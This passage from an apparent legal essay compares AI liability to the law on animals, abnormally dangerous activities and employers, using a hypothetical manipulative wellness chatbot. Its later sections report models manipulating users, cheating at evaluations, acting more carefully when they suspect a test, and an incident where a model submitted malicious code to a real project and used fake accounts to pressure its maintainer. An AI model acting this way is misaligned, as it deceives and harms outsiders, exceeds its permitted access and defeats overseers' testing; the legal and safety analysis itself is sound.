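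Nicholls thought the policy arguments were balanced evenly enough to leave the choice to Parliament. Perhaps people who choose to keep an animal they know can be dangerous should bear the risk, but the ordinary habits of common animals may be part of the "normal give and take of life", for which nobody should pay unless they were careless. He also admitted that his reading meant condition (b) excluded little, because almost any dangerous behaviour occurs in some particular circumstances. It would still exclude a cow that stumbles and falls on somebody, he said, because the danger comes from the cow's weight, which is the same at all times.

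Lord Scott dissented, and Lord Slynn agreed with him. Scott thought Parliament meant to distinguish species that are dangerous when they behave normally from species that are not. If Parliament had wanted strict liability for a species' normal behaviour, it would have classed the species as dangerous. For other animals, he thought strict liability should require an abnormal characteristic that the keeper knew about, and victims of normal behaviour could sue for negligence. He found it implausible that Parliament had imposed such a broad liability through a double negative.

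The majority's reading fits the word "or" in condition (b) more naturally, but Scott's gives the condition a clearer purpose. The bill's history also supports his reading, because Parliament redrafted the Law Commission's draft to narrow its scope after critics complained that it imposed strict liability too widely. All three judges in *Turnbull* were unhappy with the majority's interpretation, though it bound them. Maurice Kay found Scott's approach compelling and called the drafting of section 2(2) "grotesque".

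The distinction can produce odd results. Sofia Schoultz suffered a severe brain injury when the taxi she was in hit a mare that had got out of its field and walked onto the A3 in Surrey. The High Court held that condition (b) required panic, terror or something close to it, rather than any degree of fear. It found that the mare had been calm and almost stationary when the taxi hit it. The danger therefore came from the animal's size and position, and the claim against the mare's owner failed.

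A horse standing on an unlit dual carriageway at night is at least as predictable a danger as a bolting one. The two cases differ in whether the danger arose from a temporary state that the Act covers, not in how easily anyone could have foreseen a collision.

### What the keeper has to know

After *Mirvahedy*, condition (c) might still have protected most keepers if claimants had needed to prove that the keeper knew about the individual animal's behaviour. The Court of Appeal rejected that requirement in *Welsh v Stokes* (2007), a case about a horse that reared. Lord Justice Dyson said that a keeper's knowledge of how horses normally behave in certain circumstances is enough to meet the condition, without any additional knowledge about the particular horse.

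*Turnbull* shows how little knowledge the law can require of a keeper. Gem had a sore mouth after dental work, so his owner, Rebecca Warrener, fitted him with a bridle that had no bit. He had never disobeyed a rider, but Warrener knew that horses may react unpredictably to new equipment, which was why she and Turnbull tried him in an enclosed area first. Maurice Kay LJ thought this was enough evidence of knowledge, although she could have foreseen only the possibility that Gem would refuse to slow down.

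The judges were less sure whether such a rare reaction could be a characteristic. A manual on the bridle warned of an exuberant reaction in fewer than 1% of horses. Maurice Kay was inclined to accept that Gem's reaction was characteristic of horses, even if they seldom react that way. Stanley Burnton doubted whether a reaction could be characteristic of horses, even in particular circumstances, if over 99% of them did not react that way. Turnbull lost in any case because she knew as much about the risk as Warrener did and had accepted it.

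The keeper of a tiger is liable even if he believes that tigers are gentle, whereas for domestic animals section 2(2) requires actual knowledge of a dangerous characteristic. A first-time owner who did not know that horses bolt would not satisfy condition (c), unless an employee in charge of the horse knew it. Stanley Burnton therefore slightly overstated the point when he complained that the cases had left no significant difference between the keepers of wild and domestic animals. For experienced keepers, though, the knowledge required is now mostly common knowledge about the species.

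In 2008 an MP introduced a short bill to restore what he considered the Act's original balance (Hansard, 2008), and in 2009 the government consulted on modest changes. Neither led to an amendment. Courts were still applying section 2(2) to riding accidents when Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving Things 256* (2025) reported another failed claim.

### Germany and France

German law distinguishes animals by their purpose. Under section 833 of the Civil Code, the keeper of an animal must compensate anyone it injures, even if the keeper was careful and knew of no dangerous habit. German courts require only that the harm came from a danger typical of animals, chiefly that they act on their own impulses and nobody can fully predict them. The courts therefore treat an animal's unpredictability as a reason to hold its keeper liable.

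Since 1908, the law has made an exception for domestic animals that serve the keeper's profession, business or livelihood. The keeper of such an animal is not liable if he proves that he supervised it with reasonable care, or that the harm would have happened even if he had. A dairy farmer whose cows break through a sound fence may therefore owe nothing, while a family whose pony does the same must pay. A circus could not use the exception for an elephant, even one kept for business, because elephants are not domestic animals.

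Foresight still matters under the exception, but the keeper has to prove that his precautions were adequate. A farmer who knows that one bull regularly breaks fences would have to show that he kept it behind something stronger.

Article 1243 of the French Civil Code does not distinguish between wild and domestic animals, or between pets and working animals. The owner, or whoever is using the animal at the time, is liable for the damage it does, even if it has strayed or escaped. The victim does not have to prove that this person was careless or knew the animal tended to cause such harm. The owner or user can avoid liability by proving *force majeure*, an outside event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented, and the victim's own fault can reduce or exclude the compensation. In France a circus might therefore argue that a stranger's dog was such an event, although a dog's presence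 at a funfair is fairly easy to foresee.

### Who counts as the keeper

Under section 6 of the Animals Act, a person is a keeper if he owns the animal or has it in his possession. If a child under 16 owns or possesses the animal, the head of the child's household is also a keeper. An animal can therefore have several keepers. Vicki Ball, who owned a horse called Lowri, had paid a livery business to look after it for the three weeks before the accident. She admitted that she was still a keeper, although someone else was responsible for its daily care and the fences.

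One keeper can be liable to another. In *Flack v Hudson* (2001), a horse took fright at farm machinery and its rider died. She counted as a keeper because she had possession of the horse. The owner knew the horse feared farm machinery but the rider did not, so the owner could not rely on the defence that she had accepted the risk. The knowledge that mattered under condition (c) was that of the keeper being sued.

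If an animal escapes or its owner abandons it, the last keeper remains responsible until someone else becomes a keeper. Otherwise, people could end their liability by turning a dangerous dog loose. Someone who takes in a stray only to return it to its owner, or to stop it from causing damage, does not become a keeper by doing so.

The American sections apply to an "owner or possessor", so in the United States too, handing over an animal does not necessarily free the owner of liability. German courts look at who has the power to decide about the animal, pays for its upkeep in his own interest, and bears the loss if it dies. A short loan or a stay in a boarding stable usually changes none of these. Someone who takes over supervising the animal under a contract is separately liable under section 834 unless he proves that he took care or that care would have made no difference.

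In France, liability follows the use, direction and control of the animal. Courts presume that the owner has these, but the owner can show that they had passed to someone else, such as a trainer or a farrier, who is then liable instead. If Ball had kept Lowri in France, the livery business might have been liable alone, provided it had taken over more than feeding and shelter.

The table compares these rules. Its strict liability rows leave out defences based on the victim's own conduct, which exist in all four legal systems.

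| Animal and rule | Knowledge required | Whose knowledge counts | What excuses the keeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animal, United States | That animals of this kind are dangerous | No individual's, because the court classifies the species | Harm unrelated to the danger of the species |
| Dangerous species, section 2(1) of the Animals Act | That animals of this kind are dangerous | No individual's, because the court classifies the species | Nothing, because the keeper is liable for any damage the animal causes |
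| Domestic animal, section 23 of the Restatement | This animal's abnormal dangerous tendency | The owner's or possessor's, including what they had reason to know | No such knowledge, or harm from a different cause |
| Domestic animal, section 2(2) of the Animals Act | A dangerous characteristic of the individual, or of the species in particular circumstances | The keeper's, an employee's in charge of the animal, or that of a child under 16 who is also a keeper in the household | No actual knowledge, or harm from something normal at all times, such as weight |
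| Domestic animal, ordinary negligence in the United States and England | That this kind of harm was foreseeable | A reasonable person's in the keeper's position | Reasonable care |
| Pet or wild animal, Germany | None | Nobody's | Harm unrelated to the dangers typical of animals |
| Domestic working animal, Germany | None for the victim to prove | The keeper's, when a court judges the precautions | Proof of reasonable care, or that care would have made no difference |
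| Any animal, France | None | Nobody's | *Force majeure*, or proof that someone else had use, direction and control |

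## Whether AI systems fit the law on animals, and who the keeper would be

These rules apply only to animals, so a judge or legislature would have to extend them to software by analogy. The analogy is attractive because a chatbot, like an animal, acts by itself, nobody can usefully sue it, and somebody keeps it for their own purposes. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) report in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that the law classifies AI systems as objects wherever it has ruled on the matter. When an object does harm, the law usually traces the harm back to a person, as it does with products and owned animals. Otherwise the harm counts as an act of God, and nobody pays.

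In 2009, Schaerer and others proposed that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine should be liable for supervising it negligently, as the owner of a domestic animal is. In *Liability in Robotics* (2010), Kelley, Schaerer and colleagues distinguished dangerous robots from safe ones and compared the dangerous ones to dangerous dogs, which the law may ban or restrict.

Scherer's *Digital Analogues (Intro)* (2016) added the distinction between wild and domestic animals. Scherer suggested treating an AI system like a pet wolf if it seems particularly risky, as autonomous weapons do, and like a Chihuahua if it seems innocuous or has a proven safety record. Scherer's longer article, *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), surveys the possible liability schemes.

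A safety record is hard to apply as a test for a chatbot, though, because a chatbot that changes every week never builds up a record comparable to that of dogs, which gained their legal status over many generations. Courts also ignore the good record of an individual tiger.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, agree that manufacturers should be liable for what robots do, but consider the analogy to animals misleading. They argue that owners train animals but don't create them, whereas people build the whole robot, understand its circuitry completely and write its software. They see robots as simply "manufactured products with some degree of unpredictability".

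The philosopher John Danaher defends the analogy between robots and animals in *Are robots like animals?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019). He argues that domestic animals are hardly natural either, since breeders have shaped them for generations. Teams that build robots rely on other people's components and on software that may be opaque to everyone. Understanding how something works also doesn't automatically make a person responsible for it. Scientists have mapped the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but nobody holds them responsible for what the worms do. As for control, the neuroscientist José Delgado once stopped a charging bull by sending radio signals to electrodes in its brain. The law doesn't require farmers to do the same, mainly because it would be cruel, Danaher thinks.

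Danaher is right about knowledge, at least for language models, since no programmer wrote the advice that A received. But the deployer chose what to reward and kept rewarding it every week, whereas the worm researchers didn't reward the worms for anything. The deployer is like someone who gives a dog a treat whenever visitors laugh, then finds that the dog has learned to jump on them. The deployer can also restore last week's chatbot or delete it, which isn't cruel unless chatbots can suffer. These differences are reasons to expect more of the deployer than of a dog owner, so they hardly count against strict liability.

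A more important difference is that every copy of a chatbot has the same disposition, whereas a dog with no history of biting can usually bite only one person before its owner finds out. Suppose each of the wellness chatbot's 20,000 dependent users talks to it once a day, and 30% of those conversations contain the harmful advice. If the first complaint takes a week to reach the deployer, 42,000 harmful conversations will already have taken place, at 6,000 a day. A rule that makes keepers liable only for harm after the first known incident would therefore leave far more people without compensation for chatbots than for dogs.

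Animals also don't persuade people. They cause harm by biting, kicking and bolting, so the law on animals offers little guidance on victims who were talked into harming themselves. Extending it to chatbots would raise all the arguments about whether the victim chose freely.

In *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, Huberman (2021) rejects the comparison with wild animals because using autonomous machines isn't exceedingly dangerous. Automated cars, for example, will probably be safer than human drivers. That is a good argument about cars, but it doesn't show that a chatbot retrained on approval is safe. It also compares the machine with the human it replaces, whereas courts ask whether a kind of animal is likely to injure people unless someone restrains it.

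### If the chatbot is a wild animal

A court would need to decide what the species is. A reasonable category is models that companies train on gameable feedback from users. "Language models" is too broad, because it includes systems that nobody trained on users' approval, and "chatbots that tell people to stop their medication" is too narrow, because it describes the injury in hindsight.

The evidence about that category is mixed. In experiments by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, a model trained with simulated users learned to exploit them, but the version of Meta's chatbot trained most heavily on heart reactions learned, among other things, to say goodbye too often. Judges can draw on centuries of experience with tigers but only a few years with these models.

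Whether such a model is "likely" to injure people also depends on what counts as one animal. Suppose again that the wellness chatbot causes two injuries a year among its million users. If each user's copy is a separate animal, the yearly risk from each is two in a million. If the whole model is one animal and the injuries occur independently, the chance that it injures at least one person in a year is

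1 − e⁻² = 86%

The second way of counting fits chatbots better, because the copies behave alike and the deployer can change them all at once. But it would classify all sufficiently popular products, such as bicycles, as wild animals, so a court would also have to consider the risk to each user.

If the court did classify these models as wild, clean tests would no longer help the deployer, just as Hector's gentleness would not have helped the game farm if he had escaped. The deployer could be liable even if nobody had foreseen the advice about medication. Under the American rule, the injury would still have to result from what makes the category dangerous. An injury from advice that exploits a lonely user would meet that requirement, but one from confusing milligrams with micrograms would not, because training on approval does not cause that error.

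### If it is a domestic animal

A claimant would then have to prove a known propensity. Published research is the easiest evidence to find, but in the United States it could help the defence. Section 23 of the Restatement requires a tendency that is abnormal for the animal's category. Stronger evidence that chatbots trained on approval tend to exploit dependent users makes it easier for the deployer to argue that its own chatbot's tendency is normal for that category.

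Under English law since *Mirvahedy*, the tendency need not be abnormal if it appears only in particular circumstances, such as a conversation with a dependent user. But the keeper must actually know that such chatbots have the tendency, so a deployer could be liable if it had read the research but not if it had never heard of it.

A test of the same version is better evidence. If the developer had tested the model with dependent personas and found a few encouraging replies, it would have known of the tendency before licensing the model. The developer could still argue that one bad reply in a hundred is too rare to be a characteristic, as one judge in *Turnbull* doubted whether a reaction seen in fewer than 1% of horses was characteristic of them.

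An earlier incident gives notice only of the same kind of behaviour. Suppose the deployer knew from B's complaint that the chatbot had pushed B into buying the coaching plan. The complaint also gave notice of the danger to A if the known tendency is described as exploiting lonely people, but not if it is described as selling too hard. The argument about how broadly to describe a risk therefore matters as much here as in negligence.

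A developer's other models are a less reliable guide to how a model will behave than one might expect. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider unconnected to the task. Among Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Opus 4.8 in 8%, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 never. OpenAI's models ranged from 0% to 32%. Someone who knew only Opus 4.8's rate would have had reason to test Mythos 5, but no reason to expect a rate as high as 60%.

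Even a count of zero should be interpreted carefully. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but its outputs mainly cited practical obstacles rather than the attack being wrong, so it might have delivered the code in an easier setting.

Retraining a model raises the question of whether it is still the same animal. The drop from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 suggests that training can change a model's disposition almost completely. But the newer model was also more likely to suspect it was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement in newer models, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Järviniemi and colleagues work, can't rule out that those models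 were just being careful because they recognised the test.

The "reason to know" standard suggests that a chatbot's past behaviour should count against its deployer even after weekly retraining. If last week's version exploited lonely users and the deployer has since trained it further on the same ratings, a reasonable person would expect this week's version to do the same. The deployer should be able to rebut that, but only with good evidence that the behaviour has gone. Otherwise it could claim ignorance each week by releasing a new version. A record of good behaviour should count for much less than a record of exploitation, because the same training can turn a cautious chatbot into a dangerous one within two months.

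### Trainer, retrainer and operator

Suppose a chain of clinics offers the wellness chatbot to its patients under the clinics' name. One company trained the model, a second retrains it and a third operates it. The law on animals uses ownership, control and benefit to identify the keeper, and in this case those tests lead to different results.

| Test | Developer | Deployer | Clinic chain |
|---|---|---|---|
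| Ownership | Owns the original model, and perhaps the retrained one, depending on the licence | May own its changes | Owns neither version |
| Control | Can end the licence | Chooses the training signal, retrains every week and can restore an old version | Decides which patients see the chatbot and can take it offline |
| Benefit | Licence fees | Payments from the clinics | Cheaper support for patients |

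Owning the model would make the developer a keeper, just as Vicki Ball remained a keeper of her horse while a livery business looked after it. But Ball could expect to get much the same horse back, whereas the deployer changes the model every week. If the developer had instead published the model for anyone to download and modify, the developer would be more like a breeder who has sold a puppy, and the buyer would be the keeper.

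Control is a better test, because it points to whoever could have prevented the harm. In the wellness chatbot case, that is mainly the deployer. The clinics can only switch the chatbot off, and they have little reason to do so unless someone tells them about the problem. The developer's control is also weak unless it runs the model on its own computers, in which case it could cut off access at once.

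Asking who benefits from the system does little to identify the keeper, because all three companies profit from it. That test might still help exclude people who never had a commercial interest, such as a volunteer who helps patients log in.

The Animals Act allows for several keepers, so a court that followed it could hold more than one of these companies liable. Which ones would depend on whether the court classed the chatbot as a wild or a domestic animal. If it were wild, the clinics could be liable although they know nothing about its training, and D could sue whichever company has the most money. If it were domestic, each company would be liable only for a tendency that it knew about. This would usually make the deployer liable, or the developer if its own tests had revealed the problem. The clinics would not be liable unless patients or staff had reported something.

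### The fake accounts of July 2026

A cybersecurity test by AISI raised the same problem involving two organisations. Several models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and its actions affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

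Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that it came from training that favours completing tasks, though they have only indirect evidence. If they are right, the model had learned to manipulate, and the maintainer was in much the same position as D, who never used the product.

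Suppose the maintainer had accepted the code, and the code had disabled hospital equipment and injured a patient. Anthropic owned the model. AISI was running it, had deliberately given it internet access, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. AISI could also stop the test, and it ended every run within an hour of the alarm.

Under the approach of the Animals Act, Anthropic and AISI would probably both be keepers. A French court would start with Anthropic, as the owner, but could find that AISI had taken over the use, direction and control of the model. A German court might regard the test as a short loan that left Anthropic as keeper. AISI could be separately liable if it had agreed by contract to supervise the model, unless it proved that it had taken care.

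Proving care would not be easy, because AISI had no monitoring specifically for this test. The alarm came from general security monitoring. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again*, "You just don't test without monitoring." In the same article, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

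Each organisation's knowledge would matter only if Mythos 5 counted as a domestic animal. AISI knew of a general tendency to break rules, having reported in July that every model in one analysis of its cyber evaluations had tried to cheat at least some of the time. In a well-known incident, which Anthropic describes in a post about its summer research, an AI agent had also published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. But AISI says it had never before seen a model attempt social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker) against real people. Whether AISI knew of the propensity therefore depends on whether the propensity is to break rules or to deceive strangers.

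Anthropic's knowledge is harder to assess. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed three of them on 30 July, too late to warn AISI, which had stopped its own test two days earlier. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had left out the relevant ones.

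A dog owner usually learns of a dog's habits by seeing them or hearing about them, but an AI company can hold a complete record of an attack that no employee has read. The Restatement's "reason to know" standard depends on the information an owner has, and it is unclear whether a company has the information in a transcript that nobody has opened. If it doesn't, companies with the largest archives could plead ignorance of what is in them.

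All four cases arose in test environments that the same outside partner had built. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Like a contractor who puts up a faulty fence, the partner would not normally be a keeper, though it could be liable for negligence.

AISI's test was also flawed, because the instructions in some runs wrongly ruled out the intended solution. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks may make models more likely to break rules. Such a task could be a particular circumstance in which an otherwise harmless system becomes dangerous, like whatever frightened the Henleys' horses. But this can't fully explain the misbehaviour, because it also occurred in some runs where the model had the instructions it needed.

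### The chatbot as an employee

The main alternative to the animal analogy is vicarious liability, under which employers pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them carefully. Lior (2020) argues in *AI Entities as AI Agents* that the analogies with animals and products both reduce to this relationship, because in each, something that can't pay for harm acts under the control of someone who can. Lior would hold that person strictly liable, because they can prevent accidents, buy insurance and decide how much to use the system, while a victim can do little to protect herself.

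The law on employers' liability for their employees suits manipulation much better than the law on animals does, because employees talk to customers and some employees lie to them. If a human salesperson defrauds B, the employer may have to repay the $3,000 even though B suffered no physical injury. An employer also doesn't escape liability just because the customer came for some benefit, so both A and D could sue.

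Lior acknowledges that the principal, the person on whose behalf the AI acts, can be hard to identify, and that there may be several. Huberman would hold the deployer liable for wrongs the system commits in the course of its deployment. But in the version with the clinics, the clinics and the company that retrains the chatbot could each claim that the other was in charge. The AISI test raises a similar problem, because Mythos 5 was rather like a worker one employer had lent to another.

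An employer is liable only if the employee has committed a wrong. A keeper can be liable for a frightened horse without anyone asking whether the horse behaved unreasonably, so Lior is too quick to equate keepers with employers. Software owes no legal duties, so it commits no tort when it causes harm. Huberman proposes describing the system as if it had beliefs and aims, and judging its conduct accordingly. The law would treat it as a "pure legal agent", which can commit a wrong on someone else's behalf without being a legal person.

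A court could ask what wrong, if any, a human in a similar role would have committed by doing the same thing. This resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal, except that the claimant would not have to prove that the company was careless. A wellness coach who encouraged A to give up prescribed tablets, without knowing what they were for or telling A to see a doctor, would probably be negligent. B's case would be harder, because fraud requires that the salesperson knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true, and a court would have to decide what that means for a chatbot. If the chatbot only made B feel guilty about refusing, there might be no legal wrong. C would have the same difficulty as a claimant upset by a tactless human.

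For A, vicarious liability replaces a difficult question about foresight with an easier one. The deployer can plausibly deny having expected its weekly retraining to produce advice about medication. But under this rule the coach's foresight is what counts, and any sensible coach would foresee that a patient who suddenly stops taking prescribed tablets may become ill. The advantage disappears if the advice would have seemed harmless to a careful human, because the chatbot would have committed no wrong for which its employer could be liable.

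## Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

To recover under strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting, an injured person must convince a judge that the activity was dangerous and unusual enough for the rule to apply. The person need not show that an employee did something wrong, as employer liability requires, or persuade the court to treat software like an animal, as holding a chatbot's keeper liable would require.

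### A flooded mine and a polluted borehole

The rule comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), an English case about a reservoir. John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks, who owned a mill, had an engineer and a contractor build the reservoir on land above some old mine shafts. When the reservoir filled, water broke through the shafts and flooded the mine of a neighbour, Fletcher. The engineer and contractor had been careless, but the owners knew nothing about the shafts. The House of Lords still held the owners liable.

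Lord Cairns reasoned that landowners who put their land to a "non-natural use" do so at their own peril. He adopted the rule Mr Justice Blackburn had stated in the court below, that anyone who collects on his land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" must keep it in, and is liable for the natural consequences if it gets out. Teaching material from Oxford University Press includes a later definition of non-natural use as "some special use bringing with it increased danger to others".

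The mill owners were liable because a large body of water is likely to do damage if it escapes, whether or not they foresaw the route it would take.

More than a century later, in *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), the House of Lords considered whether a defendant is liable for a kind of damage that was unforeseeable. For years a tannery had spilled small amounts of a solvent used to degrease pelts. The solvent soaked into the ground and reached a borehole more than a mile away, which a water company then had to stop using. At the time of the spills, a reasonable supervisor might have worried that a large spill would overcome somebody with fumes, but not that small ones would spoil drinking water. Lord Goff held that a defendant can be liable for an escape despite taking all reasonable care, but only for damage of a foreseeable kind, so the tannery won.

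By the time of the lawsuit, people knew that the solvent polluted groundwater, and it was still seeping out from under the tannery. Goff did not hold the tannery liable for this continuing pollution either, because the solvent was by then beyond the tannery's control. The deployer of the wellness chatbot can't make the same argument, since it can restore an earlier version at any time. A developer that has published its model for anyone to download is more like the tannery.

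English courts are unlikely to extend *Rylands* to chatbots. The rule concerns things that escape from one person's land onto another's, and it doesn't cover personal injury. Lord Goff also thought that Parliament, rather than the courts, should decide whether to create general strict liability for hazardous operations.

### The American tests

American courts turned this rule about land into a rule about activities. Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1977) tells judges to consider six factors:

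- whether there is a high degree of risk to people, land or belongings
- how likely it is that any harm will be great
- whether reasonable care can't eliminate the risk
- how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage
- whether the activity is inappropriate to the place
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Section 519 also limits strict liability to the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. The operator of a lorry full of dynamite is strictly liable if the dynamite explodes, but a person run over by the lorry has to prove negligence.

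Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) replaces the six factors with two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Only the danger of the activity has to be foreseeable, so a blasting company can be liable without foreseeing whose window the debris will break.

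### When care would have been enough

In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company* (1990), the best-known American case, the defendant escaped strict liability because care could have prevented the accident. Judge Richard Posner recounts that on 2 January 1979 American Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, into a railway tank car in Louisiana. According to the trial judge, Moran, between 2,000 and 4,000 gallons leaked in a freight yard in the Chicago suburbs, and about 3,000 people had to leave the area temporarily.

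Moran held Cyanamid strictly liable, but the appeal court reversed the decision in an opinion by Posner that is now a standard part of American torts courses (Sykes 2007). Posner observed that acrylonitrile doesn't corrode the tanks that carry it. The car leaked because somebody had failed to maintain or inspect it properly, and negligence law already gives people a reason to do that. Strict liability is useful where more care would not prevent accidents and the only way to have fewer of them is to move the activity elsewhere or do less of it. Posner's model was an 1822 case about a balloonist who landed in a New York vegetable garden, where a crowd of onlookers trampled the crops. The balloonist could not have steered the balloon however careful he was, but he could have prevented the damage by not flying.

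Cambridge Water and Indiana Harbor Belt leave only a narrow range of cases for strict liability. The argument for it is stronger when care can do less to prevent manipulation. But if nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm, the claim fails under strict liability too.

| Was the kind of harm foreseeable? | Could care have prevented it? | Negligence | Abnormally dangerous activity |
|---|---|---|---|
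| Yes | Yes | Liable if careless | Not liable |
| Yes | No | Liable only if the activity itself was unreasonable | Liable if the risk was highly significant and the activity uncommon |
| No | No | Not liable | Not liable |

The first row fits the wellness chatbot best, because simple tests would have revealed the behaviour and the deployer could have changed the training data. A claimant who uses those facts to prove negligence also gives the deployer a defence to strict liability. The claimant can argue both theories in the alternative, but strict liability would require evidence that the chatbot would still be dangerous after careful retraining.

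In experiments by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, adding safety examples to the training hardly helped, and screening out harmful conversations sometimes left a subtler form of manipulation. Finding a problem is therefore easier than training it away. However, a deployer that finds a problem can restore an earlier version of the system, while an explosion cannot be reversed.

The second condition also depends on whether reasonable care includes not doing the activity at all. Ramakrishnan argues that releasing a dangerous model can itself be negligent. But if care always included the option of not doing the activity, it would eliminate every risk, even that of blasting, and nothing would be abnormally dangerous. Section 20 therefore makes sense only if it refers to care in carrying out the activity. For retraining on ratings, that care includes testing each new version but not giving up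 ratings altogether, which would mean giving up the activity.

### The arguments for including AI

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil compares developing the most advanced AI systems to blasting or keeping a pet tiger. He would hold developers liable for foreseeable harm that results from the inherent danger of creating "powerful new intelligent systems that we do not understand".

In one of his examples, a drug company has an AI system run a clinical trial of a drug with a significant risk of extreme side effects. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, though nobody asked it to, and some of them suffer those side effects. They suffered physical harm, as A did, but their claim is better in one respect. The system approached them, so it is harder to say that they sought a benefit from it.

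In an online reply to a critic, Weil concedes that calling any software project abnormally dangerous would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation", and that courts are unlikely to do so if they apply existing rules mechanically. He thinks it would still fit the reasons behind the rule. For him, the difficult question is whether the risk remains highly significant after reasonable care, and he believes the evidence on catastrophic misalignment and misuse suggests that it does.

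Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, applies the six factors to a widely used tool that selects patients for extra care and has favoured White patients over Black ones. Henson thinks the tool arguably counts as abnormally dangerous, but would drop the factors of common usage and place for AI. Dropping the place factor is reasonable, because software has no fixed location. A reservoir is safer in a desert than above a mine, but moving a chatbot's servers would not change the risk to A.

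Henson's argument from unpredictability is less convincing. She says negligence is a poor fit because AI's unpredictability makes foreseeability almost impossible to establish. But section 20 also requires a foreseeable risk, so the same unpredictability could defeat the strict liability claim. Henson's comparison with nuclear power suggests a better argument. When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act on nuclear accidents in 1957, people knew that an accident would release radiation, but not how likely or how large one might be. Research on learned manipulation may now put companies in a similar position. They can't predict which advice a chatbot will learn to give, but they know how the training can go wrong and whom it is likely to harm.

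*Just Strict Liability* (Tilley, 2022) defends strict liability even for activities that aren't very dangerous. People normally avoid hurting one another by noticing how others react and adjusting what they do. Someone who uses dynamite or an algorithm to act in their place gives up the ability to adjust, and Tilley considers that a wrong in itself, even if the technology is efficient and rarely hurts anyone. Tilley would apply negligence when a machine only assists a person who remains in control, as in a driver-assisted car, and strict liability when it replaces the person, as in a driverless car.

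The wellness chatbot replaces a human coach, so the deployer would be strictly liable on this view. Tilley also discusses defamation by automated journalism, which suggests the theory could extend beyond physical injuries to losses like B's and C's. But Tilley wrote about machines that can't read a social situation. The wellness chatbot can detect which users are lonely, and it does harm by responding to their loneliness. The wrong is better described as training a machine to read people and then rewarding it for exploiting what it detects. The theory is also very broad, since an automated telephone line replaces a human too.

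### Common usage, sellers and physical harm

Under section 20, an activity in common usage can't be abnormally dangerous, however risky it is, which is why drivers are not strictly liable for crashes. Using a chatbot is also common, but Weil argues that training a frontier model is not common usage, because few companies have the enormous computing resources it requires.

The Restatement's commentary weakens this answer. It treats supplying electricity as common even if only one company in town does it, because the wires reach almost every home. By the same reasoning, a court could call frontier development common because its products are everywhere. Ramakrishnan adds that the activity itself is spreading, since more developers will be able to build models with dangerous abilities. The rule could therefore stop applying as more people become exposed to the risk.

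Courts also usually distinguish people who use dangerous things from those who sell them. Ramakrishnan cites a 1985 Oregon case, *Burkett v. Freedom Arms*, in which the court required the danger to be inherent in the activity. Ramakrishnan also cites the Restatement's comment that the improper use of guns, rather than their sale, is dangerous. This distinction helps the developer, which licensed a model and left the retraining to somebody else. It protects the deployer much less, because the deployer runs and retrains the chatbot itself and A did not misuse it.

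The limit to physical harm is harder to overcome. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026), written after an OpenAI model test led to at least four security breaches, proposes applying the doctrine to advanced AI. ("Ultrahazardous" is an older word for abnormally dangerous.) Porcaro admits that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage, not financial loss or stolen data, but he thinks they might stretch the rule. He suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it might share the liability. In the wellness chatbot case, that could make A strictly liable to D, even though the chatbot manipulated A.

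### Benefits the developer doesn't collect

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a company pays for all the harm it causes but receives only part of the benefit it creates. Suppose the wellness chatbot's honest answers about medication are worth $5 million a year to users, beyond what they pay, and earn the deployer $1 million. Even with every reasonable precaution, the answers also cause $2 million of injuries a year. Their total benefit exceeds their harm by $4 million, but the deployer would lose $1 million a year on them, so it would make the chatbot refuse to discuss medication.

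In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English judge took the opposing view that the owner of a dangerous machine shouldn't use it if it doesn't earn enough to pay for the damage it causes. Ramakrishnan replies that real markets don't reward companies for all the good they do. He thinks liability has probably driven some highly beneficial products, such as vaccines, off the market.

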